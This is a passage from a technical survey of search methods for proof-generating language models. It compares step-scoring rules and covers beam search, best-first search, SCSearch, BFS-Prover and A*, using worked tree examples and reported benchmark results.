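NLProofS takes the minimum instead. Given statements have a score of 1. Each new conclusion u, which a step s draws from premises $v_1,\dots,v_l$, has the score

$$\text{scr}(u)=\min\big(\text{scr}(s),\,\text{scr}(v_1),\dots,\text{scr}(v_l)\big).$$

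A finished proof can be given the score of its weakest step. Creswell and Shanahan's search uses only the value function's score for the latest step.

These rules can disagree about which proof is better. Compare a proof that has three steps of 0.9 with a proof that has one step of 0.8. The product prefers the short proof, at 0.8 against 0.729. The minimum prefers the long one, at 0.9 against 0.8. With length normalisation, the choice depends on α. The sums of logarithms are −0.316 for the long proof and −0.223 for the short one, so the long proof wins once

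$$3^{\alpha}>\frac{0.316}{0.223}\approx1.42,$$

which happens at an α of about 0.32. The table adds a third proof, with nine steps of 0.99 and an early step of 0.2. It shows the normalised scores as probabilities, which does not change their order.

| Rule | Three steps of 0.9 | One step of 0.8 | Nine of 0.99, one of 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Product (α = 0) | 0.729 | 0.8 | 0.183 |
| Normalised, α = 0.5 | 0.833 | 0.8 | 0.584 |
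| Normalised, α = 1 | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.844 |
| Minimum | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| Latest step only | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.99 |

Full normalisation ranks the third proof above the single step of 0.8, because nine easy steps dilute the step of 0.2. This is a serious fault for proofs in English, since one invalid step spoils the proof. It matters less in Lean, because the step of 0.2 is a tactic that Lean has already accepted, and its low probability means only that the policy rarely generates it.

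If a step's score is the probability that the step is valid, the minimum score is the highest possible probability that all the steps are valid. For example, if three steps are each valid with probability 0.9, the probability that all three are valid is 0.9 when their errors always occur together, 0.729 (the product) when the errors are independent, and 0.7 when they never occur together. A search that ranks proofs by the minimum may therefore return a long proof that is more likely to contain an error than a shorter one it rejected.

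Still, the minimum does not discourage a model from spelling out an argument in small, safe steps. It is also unaffected when two later steps use the same conclusion, whereas a product would count the steps behind that conclusion twice. On EntailmentBank's validation questions, NLProofS's proofs averaged 2.9 steps, compared with 2.7 for the same policy without search and 3.2 for the reference proofs. But the minimum ignores everything except the weakest step, so a proof with steps scored 0.6, 0.9 and 0.9 ties with one whose three steps all score 0.6. Yang and colleagues describe it as just one simple option and did not compare it with others.

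The argument for length normalisation in Lean is that a plain sum of log-probabilities can keep a search near the start of the proof. A path of sixteen tactics with a probability of 0.8 each has a total probability of 0.028, so a search ranked by the plain sum would first expand a state one step from the start that the policy reached with a probability of 0.03. With α = 0.5, the long path scores −0.89 and the one-step path −3.51, so the search continues the long path first.

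How much this helps in practice is unclear. Xin and colleagues set α to 0 while they collected training data and to 0.5 in their main test on miniF2F, but they did not run the same test with different values of α. Pooling the proofs from their searches with α at 0, 0.5 and 1 raised the share of solved problems from 70.83% to 72.95%, but it also used more attempts, so the extra proofs may have little to do with α.

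Search scored by a plain sum can find long proofs when the policy is good enough. In their training rounds, α was 0 throughout, and the average length of the proofs found rose from 10.2 tactics in an earlier round to 16.7 in a later one.

### What the policy and the verifier each contribute

Yang and colleagues ran NLProofS with the average of both scores, with each score alone, and without search. They counted proofs that completely match the reference on EntailmentBank's Task 2 and correct answers on RuleTaker.

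| Scores used in the search | EntailmentBank, fully correct proofs | RuleTaker, correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| Policy and verifier | 33.3% | 99.3% |
| Policy only | 31.9% | 67.0% |
| Verifier only | 29.7% | 99.3% |
| No search | 31.8% | 64.3% |

On EntailmentBank, a search that used only the policy's score was no better than no search, and one that used only the verifier's score was worse. The differences are small. The full search gained 1.5 points, which is about as large as the variation between runs (standard deviations of 0.8 to 1.5 points over five runs).

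The drop is larger with the verifier alone. This search chose the right set of given statements almost as often as the full system, in 57.8% of proofs against 58.8%, but the share of proofs with exactly the right steps fell from 34.4% to 30.4%. It probably found the same facts but combined them in a different order or grouping. Nothing in the verifier's scoring favors the reference's arrangement, while the policy was trained on such arrangements. Some of the proofs that this test marked as wrong may therefore have been valid.

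RuleTaker gives the opposite result because the task is different. Every hypothesis in EntailmentBank is provable, so the scores only have to rank attempts to prove something true. A RuleTaker statement may be provable, disprovable or neither. NLProofS tries to prove both the statement and its negation, formed by adding "I don't think" to the front. A simple classifier then uses the two proof scores to choose one of the three answers. For this to work, the score must be high for a true hypothesis and low for a false one.

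The policy never learned to give low scores because its training data contained only valid steps towards provable hypotheses. Given a false hypothesis, it tends to write a high-scoring proof of it. Suppose it gives 0.9 to its best proof that the lion is nice and 0.85 to its best proof that the lion isn't. These scores are so close that they give the classifier little evidence for either answer. A verifier trained on invalid steps can lower the second score to, say, 0.05, which makes the answer clear.

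Without the verifier's score, answer accuracy on RuleTaker fell from 99.3% to 67.0%, while proof accuracy fell only from 99.2% to 91.4%. The system still found most of the proofs, but the scores did not show which hypothesis was true. The verifier did so well on these template sentences that adding the policy's score made no difference.

### What a high proof score shows

For a proof in English, a high score means that the scorer detected no error, or judged the proof less wrong than the others it was compared with. Creswell and Shanahan printed the ten ProofWriter proofs that their value function rated highest. It gave each a probability above 0.9999 of being correct, but three contain an invalid step. In one, a rule requires a single thing to be green and to need the mouse, and the proof applies it because the dog is green and the bald eagle needs the mouse.

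The other two make the same mistake, using two animals where the rule requires one. All three reach the right answer because their conclusions happen to be true. The reference proofs of those conclusions are longer.

Low scores can also be misleading. The five lowest-rated proofs each had a probability below 1 in 20,000, yet four of them match the reference proof step for step. Two of those four are the same proof, once for a question and once for its negation. These fifteen cases are extremes, so we can't use them to estimate how often the value function is wrong, but they show that even its most confident ratings can be wrong.

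In an example from EntailmentBank, a proof's score depends on the rule for combining step scores. The highest-rated proof with three steps concerns the air mass that forms over the ocean near the equator. Its first step takes the facts that air around the equator receives direct sunlight and that air masses formed close to the ocean are humid, and concludes that air masses formed close to the ocean receive direct sunlight, which does not follow. The last step, that air which increases in temperature will be warm, is fine, and the proof received a probability of about 0.99. A rule that keeps the lowest step score could have given the proof a low score, if the value function had scored the first step low.

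In NLProofS's ordinary output, 77% of steps are valid. If errors are independent, a proof of average length (2.9 steps) has about a 47% chance of containing none, even though the search looks for high-scoring proofs. Searching more candidates does not necessarily improve these odds, because each one is another chance for a flawed proof to score highly by luck.

In Lean, a high score on a partial proof means that the policy assigns a high probability to the steps so far, or that a trained model predicts the proof will be finished soon. It does not guarantee that the remaining goals are provable.

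Anyone who builds a search over English proofs can test the scorer in two ways before relying on it. One is to label a few hundred steps by hand and check whether about 90% of the steps scored near 0.9 are valid. The other, which comes from RuleTaker, is to run the search on statements known to be false and compare the scores of the best proofs it finds with the scores for true statements. If the scores for false statements are as high, the scorer may still help choose among proofs of a statement known to be true, but it cannot help decide whether a statement is true.

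## Beam search: keeping a fixed number of partial proofs

In each round, beam search extends every partial proof it holds, ranks the results together, and keeps the best few. A beam of width one, ranked by the policy's probability, is greedy decoding.

### The procedure

Creswell and Shanahan's search generates P candidate steps for each trace (the expansion width) and keeps B traces (the beam width), where B can't exceed P.

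1. Start from an empty trace and generate P candidate first steps.
2. Score each candidate with the value function and keep the best B.
3. Generate P candidate next steps for each of the B traces, which gives B × P longer traces.
4. Score these and keep the best B.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 until the halter has stopped every trace.

Step 4 selects B continuations from those of all the traces combined, so it may keep several from one trace and none from another.

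Each candidate needs one call to the selection model, one to the inference model and one to the value function. The first round generates P candidates and each later round generates B × P, so T rounds generate P + (T − 1)BP. With P = 8, B = 4 and T = 5, that is 136 candidates and 408 calls, plus calls to the halter. Greedy decoding takes ten calls for the same five steps. The inference model receives only the selected statements, so two candidates for the same trace that select the same statements can safely share one inference call.

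*ProofWala* (Thakur, Tsoukalas et al., 2025) describes a beam search for the proof assistants Lean and Rocq. The policy proposes tactics for every state in the beam, the proof assistant runs them, and the search drops the ones that fail. If a tactic finishes the proof, the search stops, whatever that proof's score. Otherwise it ranks the new states by the policy's log-probabilities and keeps the best. It fails when no states are left or the time limit, usually 600 seconds, runs out. One parameter sets both the number of tactics per state and the number of states kept, so a width of 8 means running up to 64 tactics in a round.

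The beam is fixed before each round starts, so its tactics can run in parallel. Thakur and colleagues keep a pool of copies of the proof assistant, each already at one of the beam's states. With a small policy of 220 million parameters, the share of miniF2F problems solved within five attempts rose from 22.5% to 26.2% when they raised the number of processors from 8 to 20. They attribute the gain to testing more tactics per state.

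Lean and Rocq also do much of the pruning. On GeoCoq, a library of geometry proofs in Rocq, one of these policies found proofs averaging 9.2 tactics, with search trees averaging 17.1 states. A proof of nine tactics passes through ten states. If both averages cover the same theorems, only about seven states were outside the proof, so a beam of moderate width would rarely have been full.

### A worked example

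In the tree below, each number is the policy's probability for that step, and a path's score is the product of the probabilities along it. A dead end is a state where every tactic the policy proposes fails.

```
start
├─ A   0.6
│  ├─ A1   0.2   (dead end)
│  └─ A2   0.1   (dead end)
├─ B   0.3
│  ├─ B1   0.9
│  │  └─ finished proof   0.9
│  └─ B2   0.05
└─ C   0.1
```

Greedy decoding takes A, then A1, and gets stuck. Beam search with width 2 also ranks A highest after one round, but it keeps B as well.

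| Round | Expanded | Candidates and their path scores | Kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | start | A 0.6, B 0.3, C 0.1 | A, B |
| 2 | A, B | B1 0.27, A1 0.12, A2 0.06, B2 0.015 | B1, A1 |
| 3 | B1, A1 | finished proof 0.243 | |

The search finds the proof in five expansions, counting both states in the last round. The proof's score is 0.3 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.243.

Suppose instead that the first step gives B a probability of 0.1 and C a probability of 0.3, and that C leads only to a dead end, C1, with a probability of 0.1. A beam of width 2 keeps A and C. In the second round, the candidates are A1 at 0.12, A2 at 0.06 and C1 at 0.03. The search keeps A1 and A2, then fails in the third round. The path through B would have reached 0.09 by the second round, enough for second place, but the search had already discarded B and cannot return to it.

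A beam of width 3 keeps A, C and B, and then A1, B1 and A2. It finds the proof, with a score of 0.081, in seven expansions.

### What pruning costs

Beam search never returns to a discarded partial proof, so it can miss a proof even when the policy's candidates contain one. It can also miss the highest-scoring proof. In the changed tree, if A1 were not a dead end and a step of 0.5 finished the proof from there, beam search with width 2 would return that proof, which scores 0.06, although the one through B scores 0.081. This wouldn't matter in Lean, because both are proofs, but in English the search would return the proof that its own scorer rates lower.

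A wider beam can miss a proof that a narrower one finds. Suppose the first step produces partial proofs A, B and C, with path scores of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. A's only promising child scores 0.25. B's child scores 0.09 and leads to the proof. C has two children that score 0.1 each and lead to no proof. A beam of width 2 drops C, so B's child ranks second and survives. A beam of width 3 expands C, whose two children push B's child into fourth place, so the search drops it.

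How much it matters to miss the highest-scoring path depends on the scorer. Meister, Vieira and Cotterell (2020) note in *Best-First Beam Search* that in machine translation, beam search often produces better output than an exact search for the sequence the model scores highest. That sequence tends to be too short, and pruning tends to discard it. Proofs written in English have a similar problem, since the highest-scoring proof may contain an invalid step that the scorer rates highly, and an exhaustive search would find that proof more reliably than beam search.

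### Duplicates, repeats and unfair comparisons

A beam often fails because it fills with nearly identical proofs. In the cow puzzle, "the cow visits the lion" and "the lion gets a visit from the cow" would take up two places but express the same inference. Proofs can also differ only in the order of their steps. If a proof needs four conclusions that don't depend on one another, it can derive them in 24 orders, and all 24 traces end up with the same statements. A beam of five may then hold five versions of one argument, and when that argument fails, all five fail.

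Creswell and Shanahan's highest-rated ProofWriter trace derives "the rabbit needs the rabbit" three times, taking five steps where the reference proof takes three. Their next-ranked trace takes four steps instead of three because it also derives that the bald eagle sees the cow, which the proof never uses. Their score depends only on the latest step, so repeating a highly rated step does not lower a trace's score. Multiplying the step scores would hardly discourage repetition either, since repeating a step rated 0.99 lowers the product by 1%.

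Beam search can also drop the better trace when step sizes differ, because it compares traces that have taken the same number of steps but may have covered different amounts of the proof. Suppose one trace takes large steps scored 0.85 and another takes steps half the size scored 0.9. The small-step trace leads by 0.9 to 0.85 after one round and by 0.81 to 0.72 after two. But if the proof takes two large steps or four small ones, the finished scores are 0.72 for the large-step trace and 0.66 for the small-step trace. A narrow beam may have dropped the large-step trace by then. The policy's probability is also biased against long tactics, which can make this worse. In principle, an estimate of the remaining work, like the one George and colleagues train for Lean, corrects for step size.

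Removing duplicates is the remedy that takes the least computation. In ProofWala's pseudocode the new states form a set, so two tactics that lead to the same state should take up only one place in the beam. For proofs written in English, a search can compare the conclusions that two traces have reached, ignoring order, and reject any step whose conclusion is already in the context. This would miss paraphrases. A model that checks whether two sentences mean the same thing could catch them, but it might merge sentences that differ in a detail the proof needs.

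Yu, Gao and Wang (2023), in *OVM, Outcome-supervised Value Models for Planning in Mathematical Reasoning*, fill the beam with non-duplicate sequences first. They mention this for Game of 24, a puzzle of combining four numbers with basic arithmetic to make 24. The puzzle has few possible steps, so their model often wrote the same step twice.

### Sampling the survivors

Xie and colleagues make the pruning random. For each of k partial solutions they sample n next steps, which gives nk candidates. They then draw k survivors without replacement, with probabilities

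$$P(s^{1:t})\propto\exp\!\left(\frac{\mathcal{E}(s^{1:t})}{\tau}\right),$$

where $s^{1:t}$ is a candidate's first t steps, $\mathcal{E}$ is its score (the weighted product of the policy's probability and the model's rating of its own steps), and τ is a temperature. As τ approaches 0, the draw always picks the k best candidates, which is ordinary beam search.

In the changed tree, A scores 0.6, C scores 0.3 and B scores 0.1. With a beam of width 2, B survives the first round about 12% of the time at τ = 0.1 and about 48% of the time at τ = 0.5, which is not far from the 67% it would get if the scores were ignored. B's child must then survive another draw, so at each τ the chance of finding the proof is lower than B's chance of surviving the first round.

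The temperature τ also has to fall as the solution grows. $\mathcal{E}$ is a product of numbers below 1, so after a few steps every candidate's score is small and the differences between scores are smaller still. Suppose two candidates have scores of 0.03 and 0.01 at the fifth step. If τ is still 0.1, the better one is only 1.2 times as likely to be drawn first, although its score is three times as high. Xie and colleagues multiply τ by a factor α = 0.5 after each step, so by the fifth step τ is 0.00625 and the better candidate is about 25 times as likely to be drawn first. Their own reason for the decay is that randomness would otherwise accumulate along the chain.

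On GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, the search with τ = 0 got 80.2% right, using OpenAI's Codex to write each solution as a short program. A single solution written without search got 72.0%. Drawing the survivors at random and taking a majority vote over the final answers gave 85.5%, against 80.4% for a vote over independently sampled solutions. The search used about 550,000 tokens per problem and the plain vote about 7,400. On a smaller model, with roughly equal token budgets, the search scored 46.1% and the plain vote 41.8%. These results are from 2023, and newer models have since overtaken the ones tested.

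The comparisons with the baselines don't isolate the effect of random pruning, because the baselines also lack the self-rating. Xie and colleagues did vary the randomness on its own, and more of it generally made the best single solution worse and the majority vote better. A Lean prover doesn't need a vote, since one finished proof is enough. It gains from randomness when it attempts the same theorem repeatedly, particularly if it generates its tactics by beam decoding, because every attempt would then be identical without random pruning.

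Random pruning can't create variety that the candidates lack. On a task of counting objects, where Codex was already right 96.7% of the time, the search reached 96.8%. Xie and colleagues suggest that a confident model writes similar steps even at a high temperature, which leaves the search little to choose from. Random pruning also doesn't prevent duplicates, because each copy of a step gets its own chance of being drawn. A system that uses both random pruning and deduplication should remove duplicates before it samples.

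### Checking steps before keeping them

Zhu and colleagues keep the pruning deterministic and change the score. In their deductive beam search, the policy proposes steps, but its probabilities don't affect the ranking. The search multiplies their verifier's ratings along each path and keeps the best m of the m × n candidates. They set m to 5 and n to 10, so the search keeps 5 of 50 candidates.

In one example, James runs three sprints, three times a week. Under greedy decoding, a small Llama 2 model wrote that three times a week equals 3 × 7 = 21 sprints. The verifier rated this step 0.0102. A path's score is the product of its step ratings, so one such step cuts the score to about a hundredth of what it was, and the search drops the path once five others score higher.

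To test the verifier, Zhu and colleagues mixed the reference step with nine steps written by the same small model and had the verifier rank all ten. It ranked the reference step first 41% of the time and in the top five 86% of the time. At that rate, a beam that kept five of ten steps would lose the reference step about once in seven rounds. The actual search is more selective, since it keeps only five of 50 steps. However, some of the nine other steps in the test may also have been valid, so losing the reference step doesn't always mean losing the solution.

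On GSM8K, deductive beam search raised the accuracy of the smallest Llama 2 model from 22.0% under greedy decoding to 31.2%, and that of ChatGPT from 68.8% to 75.9%. On StrategyQA, however, it lowered the accuracy of the 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 model from 66.2% to 64.6%. StrategyQA's yes-or-no questions depend heavily on general knowledge, and checking inferences does little to help a model that starts from a wrong fact.

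A verifier that rates only validity also does nothing to keep useful steps in the beam. Yu and colleagues measured the effect by running the same beam search with two different scoring models. Their search holds b partial solutions and samples K new steps per round, K/b for each. Widening the beam therefore doesn't increase the amount of text generated per round, whereas in Creswell and Shanahan's procedure that amount grows with the beam width B. After each round, the search keeps the b partial solutions with the highest scores. One scoring model, the value model, was trained on whether finished solutions had the right answer, so its score for a partial solution estimates the chance of success from there. The other was trained to judge whether each step is correct.

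In Game of 24, a correct step is often useless. From the numbers 1, 2, 3 and 4, the step 4 + 3 = 7 is correct, but it leaves 1, 2 and 7, which can't make more than 21. With 20 samples and no pruning before the end, the value model picked a correct answer for 65.3% of the puzzles and the step checker for 60.3%. With a beam of four, the value model's accuracy rose to 78.7%, while the step checker's fell to 24.0%. With a beam of one, the step checker got 6.0%, below the 11% from greedy decoding without a scorer.

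On GSM8K, the two kinds of scorer led to right answers about equally often. When Yu and colleagues counted a step as good only if it also helped to reach the answer, 98.6% of the labels stayed the same on GSM8K, compared with 56.9% in Game of 24. English proofs with distractors are probably more like Game of 24, since most valid inferences from 25 science statements don't help prove the goal. Pruning for such proofs should not depend on a verifier alone. The policy's probability, which NLProofS averages with the verifier's score, gives at least some indication of whether a step is relevant.

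### Running a beam with a priority queue

Ordinary beam search expands every partial proof in the beam, including those with such low scores that they have little chance of winning. Meister and colleagues avoid much of this work by running the beam with a priority queue. They developed the method for generating text token by token, but it works the same way with reasoning steps. For a beam of width k:

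1. Put the empty proof in the queue.
2. Take out the partial proof with the highest score, whatever its length. If k partial proofs of that length have already come out and gone on to expansion, discard it.
3. Otherwise, expand it and put its continuations in the queue.
4. Stop when a finished proof comes out at the top.

If adding a step can never raise a path's score, this procedure returns the same proof as beam search and never expands more partial proofs than beam search does. Partial proofs of the same length leave the queue in order of score, because the parent of a higher-scoring one scores at least as high and so leaves the queue before any lower-scoring one. The first k to leave at each length are therefore the k that beam search would keep. The first finished proof to leave the queue is the best in the beam, because everything still in the queue scores no higher and can't improve.

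On the first tree above, with k = 2, the queue returns the start, A, B and B1, and then the finished proof, which scores 0.243. This takes four expansions instead of the five that ordinary beam search needs, because A1, which scores 0.12, never reaches the top of the queue. With k = 3, ordinary beam search needs seven expansions and the queue still needs four. C survives the first round of ordinary beam search, but its score of 0.1 is lower than the finished proof's, so it never reaches the top of the queue.

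On German-to-English translation, Meister and colleagues found that their queue-based search made an average of 169 model calls per sentence at a width of 10, compared with 229 for standard beam search, and 1,168 compared with 9,770 at a width of 500. The translations were identical. Model calls took more than 99% of the computing time in their experiments, so the time spent managing the queue was negligible. In proof search, an expansion also includes running tactics or a verifier, so avoiding one saves more time. However, the queue is harder to parallelize because its order depends on the result of each expansion, whereas beam search can expand a whole round in one batch.

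The queue also needs more memory. Ordinary beam search stores k partial proofs at a time, but the queue may have to store up to k for every length. Meister and colleagues offer a variant with a fixed capacity, which drops the lowest-scoring of the shortest partial proofs when the queue is full. This can change the result, but translation quality stayed about the same in their experiments.

The first finished proof to leave the queue is guaranteed to have the best score only if scores cannot rise as a proof grows. A sum of log-probabilities, a product of verifier ratings and the minimum over steps meet this condition, but Creswell and Shanahan's score, which rates only the latest step, and BFS-Prover's length-normalised score do not. For example, suppose a path of four tactics has log-probabilities that sum to −2. With α = 0.5, its score is −2/√4 = −1. If the policy is nearly certain of every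 later tactic, the score rises to about −2/√16 = −0.5 at sixteen tactics. A finished proof with a score of −0.6 would leave the queue before the four-tactic path, even though that path could lead to a better-scoring proof.

For scores that can rise by a limited amount, Meister and colleagues continue the search until no partial proof in the queue could overtake the best finished one. They state that this restores the match with beam search. It prevents stopping too early, but the limit of k per length can still make the search discard a better partial proof. This happens when k others of the same length leave the queue before a low-scoring parent produces it.

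None of this matters for a Lean prover that stops at the first finished proof. Such a prover could also drop the limit of k, so that it never discards a partial proof. The search then becomes ordinary best-first search. On the changed tree, it would expand A, C and A1 before returning to B.

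## Best-first search: ordering partial proofs in a priority queue

Because best-first search never discards a valid partial proof, it can return to one with a low score hundreds of expansions later.

### The loop

1. Put the start of the proof in the queue.
2. Take out the partial proof with the highest score.
3. Have the policy generate candidate next steps for it.
4. Drop the steps that Lean, or a verifier for English, rejects.
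5. Score the longer partial proofs that remain and put them in the queue.
6. Go back to step 2. Stop when a finished proof comes out of the queue, the queue is empty or the budget has run out.

On the first tree from the beam search example, best-first search takes the same four expansions as running the beam with a queue. On the changed tree, where B has 0.1 and C has 0.3, a beam of width 2 discarded B and failed, but best-first search finds the proof in six expansions.

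| Expansion | Taken out | Queue afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | start | A 0.6, C 0.3, B 0.1 |
| 2 | A | C 0.3, A1 0.12, B 0.1, A2 0.06 |
| 3 | C | A1 0.12, B 0.1, A2 0.06, C1 0.03 |
| 4 | A1 | B 0.1, A2 0.06, C1 0.03 |
| 5 | B | B1 0.09, A2 0.06, C1 0.03, B2 0.005 |
| 6 | B1 | finished proof 0.081, A2 0.06, C1 0.03, B2 0.005 |

A1 is a dead end, so expanding it adds nothing to the queue, and the search expands B next. A beam of width 3 needed seven expansions to find the same proof.

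*Learning to Plan by Looking Back* specifies the remaining details of a working search for Lean. When partial proofs tie, the search expands the one that entered the queue first. It runs each state's 32 tactics in order of score, after removing duplicates. An attempt ends after 100 expansions or about 600 seconds. A single tactic may run for 300 seconds, so two that hang could use up the whole time limit.

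If two paths lead to the same state, the search keeps one entry, with the priority of the path that got there first. This can leave a good state too far back in the queue. Suppose B1 and C1 in the changed tree were the same state. The search would reach it first through C, give it a priority of 0.03, and expand A2 before it, although the path through B would give it 0.09. Raising the entry to the better priority would avoid the extra expansion.

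### When the first finished proof is the best one

When scores can't rise along a path, the first finished proof to leave the queue has the highest score of all the proofs that the policy's candidates allow. The search discards nothing, so any proof it has not yet completed must begin with a partial proof still in the queue, and can't score higher than that beginning. For the beam with a queue, the first finished proof was only the best of those the beam had kept.

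The guarantee holds only if the search continues until it removes a finished proof from the queue. In the version of the changed tree where a step of 0.5 finishes the proof from A1, the search creates this proof, which scores 0.06, at its fourth expansion, while B is still in the queue with 0.1. If the search continues, it expands B and B1 and returns the better proof, which scores 0.081. Stopping at the first finished proof it created would take two fewer expansions but return the proof that scores 0.06.

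Length normalisation breaks the guarantee because a path's score can then rise as steps are added. With α = 1, the score is the geometric mean of the path's step probabilities. In the same tree, the path through A scores 0.6 after one step, 0.35 after two and 0.39 when finished, while the path through B scores 0.1, 0.3 and 0.43. The search expands the start, A and A1, and then takes the finished proof through A from the queue. It misses the higher-scoring proof through B because B's score of 0.1 is not an upper bound on the scores of proofs that begin with B.

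Meister and colleagues' remedy of continuing until nothing in the queue could overtake the finished proof is of little use here. With a limit of ten steps, B could in principle reach a geometric mean of 0.79 if its next nine steps each had probability 1. Bounds this loose would force the search to expand almost every partial proof. The combined score of George and colleagues can also rise, because the predicted number of remaining steps falls as a proof nears its end.

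A Lean prover that stops at the first finished proof doesn't need the guarantee, so its designers can use any priority that finds proofs quickly.

### A queue of statement pairs: SCSearch

SCSearch, by Bostrom and colleagues, keeps a priority queue of steps it has not yet taken. Each entry is a pair of statements, and its priority is a prediction of how useful it would be to combine them. Lean provers usually run a tactic first and then score the resulting state. Scoring first saves time when scoring a step is faster than taking it. SCSearch's scorer has 350 million parameters, compared with 3 billion for its step model.

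With 25 given statements, the queue starts with 300 unordered pairs. The system removes the pair with the highest priority, and the step model samples one conclusion from it. If the conclusion is new, another model checks whether it entails the goal. If it doesn't, the system pairs the conclusion with every given statement and every earlier conclusion, and adds these pairs to the queue. The system can expand at most 20 pairs. If every expansion gives a new conclusion, there are 44 statements and 946 possible pairs by the 20th expansion, so the system combines about 2% of them.

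Bostrom and colleagues compared several ways of ordering the queue. The table gives the share of provable goals that each one reached.

| Priority of a pair | Without distractors | With distractors |
|---|---|---|
| First come, first served | 33.5% | 5.3% |
| Words the two statements share | 19.4% | 1.8% |
| Step model unlikely to copy its input | 19.7% | 0.9% |
| Trained model, without the goal | 28.2% | 7.9% |
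| Shared words, including words shared with the goal | 31.7% | 26.5% |
| Trained model, with the goal | 45.0% | 47.4% |
| The same, with a better-trained step model (full system) | 48.8% | 52.9% |

First-come order tries every pair of given statements before any pair that contains a new conclusion. With 300 pairs of given statements and 20 expansions, it can only reach goals one step away. When it did reach a goal with distractors present, it took 10.6 expansions on average, about the average expected if the right pair were equally likely to be anywhere among the first twenty.

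Two of the rules that ignore the goal did worse than no rule at all. Counting shared words probably failed because the distractors are worded like the useful statements. The copying rule relies on the step model's tendency to repeat one of its inputs when the two don't fit together. A low probability of copying therefore suggests that the statements fit, but many pairs of science facts fit together without helping to prove the goal. Also counting the words shared with the goal raised the result from 1.8% to 26.5% without any training, which is more than three times the result of the trained model that was not given the goal.

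A priority that favours statements close to the goal might also lead the system to "prove" goals that don't follow. To test this, Bostrom and colleagues matched each valid goal with a similarly worded goal that the statements don't support, then measured how often the system was more confident about a valid goal than an invalid one. With distractors, this happened 68% of the time with first-come order and 85% with the full system, so the goal-aware priority made the system better at telling valid goals from invalid ones.

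Scoring every pair with a language model takes a lot of computation when there are thousands of statements. In *Deductive Additivity for Planning of Natural Language Proofs*, Sprague, Bostrom and colleagues (2023) tried a priority that is faster to compute in the same loop. They converted each statement into a vector, added the vectors of each pair, and ranked the pairs by how close the sum was to the goal's vector. This priority worked poorly. Conclusions usually lay close to the sum of their premises, but the sum of one correct premise and one random statement was often close to the conclusion too, and these are the pairs a search most needs to distinguish from the correct ones.

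### A queue of Lean states: BFS-Prover

In BFS-Prover, each entry in the queue is a Lean proof state, and its priority is the length-normalised score. Xin and colleagues set the expansion width to 2 in their main test and allowed 600 expansions per attempt. Each expansion removes one state from the queue and adds at most two, so the queue never has more than 601 states. With a width of 32, it could have 18,601. Reducing the width makes the search go deeper, as raising α does, because fewer shallow states compete with the deep ones. But the right tactic is then more often missing from a state's candidates, so BFS-Prover compensates by making up to 2,048 attempts at each theorem.

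The policy, a model with 7 billion parameters, first learns from existing proofs in mathlib. It then trains on proofs that it finds itself, for a collection of about 900,000 formal statements without proofs. Xin and colleagues produced many of these by automatically translating mathematics problems into Lean. Each round of training has three stages:

1. The prover filters out the easy theorems with beam decoding.
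2. It tries the remaining theorems with sampled tactics. When it finds a proof, every pair of a state and the tactic applied to it becomes training data.
3. Xin and colleagues train a new policy. After a round with plenty of new proofs, they fine-tune the original base model on all the pairs collected so far. After a round with few, they instead train the current policy on the contrast between successful and failed tactics.

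The policy for the main test came from ten rounds and then one more round of training on failed tactics.

A priority queue is hard to parallelise within one search, so Xin and colleagues search for proofs of many theorems in parallel. Each machine runs 96 searches at once, and these share eight copies of the policy, each on its own graphics processor. Requests from different theorems keep the processors busy, and speed grows almost in proportion to the number of machines.

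The rise in average proof length between training rounds, from 10.2 tactics to 16.7, probably overstates how much the policy improved. Most proofs in the earlier sample had 6 to 12 tactics, and some in the later one had more than 30. Theorems leave the collection once proved, so the prover works on harder ones in later rounds, and these tend to need longer proofs.

### Too little exploration, and a bias against long proofs

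Researchers often object that best-first search in theorem proving explores too little, since it keeps following the paths the policy prefers and may never reach a valid but unlikely one. Another common objection is that it favours short paths, because every tactic lowers the sum of log-probabilities.

Length normalisation addresses the objection about long proofs, but it makes the lack of exploration worse. Suppose that A has a probability of 0.6 and leads to a long series of harmless rewrites, each with a probability of 0.95, that never finish the proof, while B has a probability of 0.1 and leads to the proof. With a plain sum, the search expands 35 states in A's branch before their score drops below B's. With α = 0.5, it would expand almost 2,000, but a BFS-Prover attempt ends after 600 expansions.

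BFS-Prover explores by making many random attempts. Sampling can turn up an unlikely tactic or leave out a misleading one. If the policy draws two tactics from A, B and C with probabilities 0.6, 0.1 and 0.3, there is a 7% chance that it draws B and not A. Over 64 attempts, the chance that this happens at least once is 99%.

Repeated attempts work less well when a proof needs several unlikely tactics. If it needs three tactics that each have a 7% chance of being sampled, an attempt succeeds about once in 2,900 times, and 2,048 attempts give roughly even odds of finding the proof. Training can improve these odds. When a sampled search finds a proof the policy considered unlikely, the next policy trains on that proof and gives its tactics a higher probability.

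Training also helps with long proofs, since the proofs in the training rounds grew longer without any length normalisation.

The usual alternative is Monte Carlo tree search, which gives extra priority to rarely visited states and typically rates states with a value function. *Aristotle* (2025), a Lean prover, uses this method, with one model both proposing tactics and rating states. It samples more tactics from a state as the search returns to it. Xin and colleagues doubt that the method's success in chess and Go carries over to proofs, because a game ends in a win or a loss, while a failing proof attempt can go on indefinitely, which makes its progress hard to judge.

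### A*: adding an estimate of the remaining cost

Another way to remove the bias against long proofs is to charge each partial proof for the steps it still needs. A* search, which dates from 1968, ranks a partial proof s by

$$f(s)=g(s)+h(s),$$

where g is the cost so far and h is an estimate of the remaining cost. The lowest total comes out of the queue first.

Let the cost of a tactic be minus the logarithm of its probability. If h, A*'s estimate of the remaining cost, is always 0, A* is the same as best-first search with a plain sum, also known as Dijkstra's algorithm. In the earlier example, a plain sum ranked a path of sixteen tactics, which costs 3.57, behind a state one step from the start, which costs 3.51. Suppose that the proof takes seventeen tactics along either path and that h adds about 0.22 for each remaining one. The long path's total is then 3.79 and the other state's is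 7.08, so A* continues the long path.

If h is admissible, meaning it never overestimates the remaining cost, the first finished proof that A* takes out of the queue has the lowest cost. As before, this is because any proof not yet completed begins with a partial proof in the queue, and that partial proof's total is no higher than the cost of the whole proof.

The accuracy of h determines how many expansions the search saves. In the changed tree, a perfect estimate would give A and C an infinite remaining cost, so the search would expand only the start, B and B1. An overestimate can make the search return a higher-cost proof first. In the version where A1 leads to a proof, that proof costs 2.81 and the one through B costs 2.51. If h puts B's remaining cost at 3 instead of 0.21, B's estimated total is 5.3, and the search returns the proof through A1.

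#### Estimates with a guarantee

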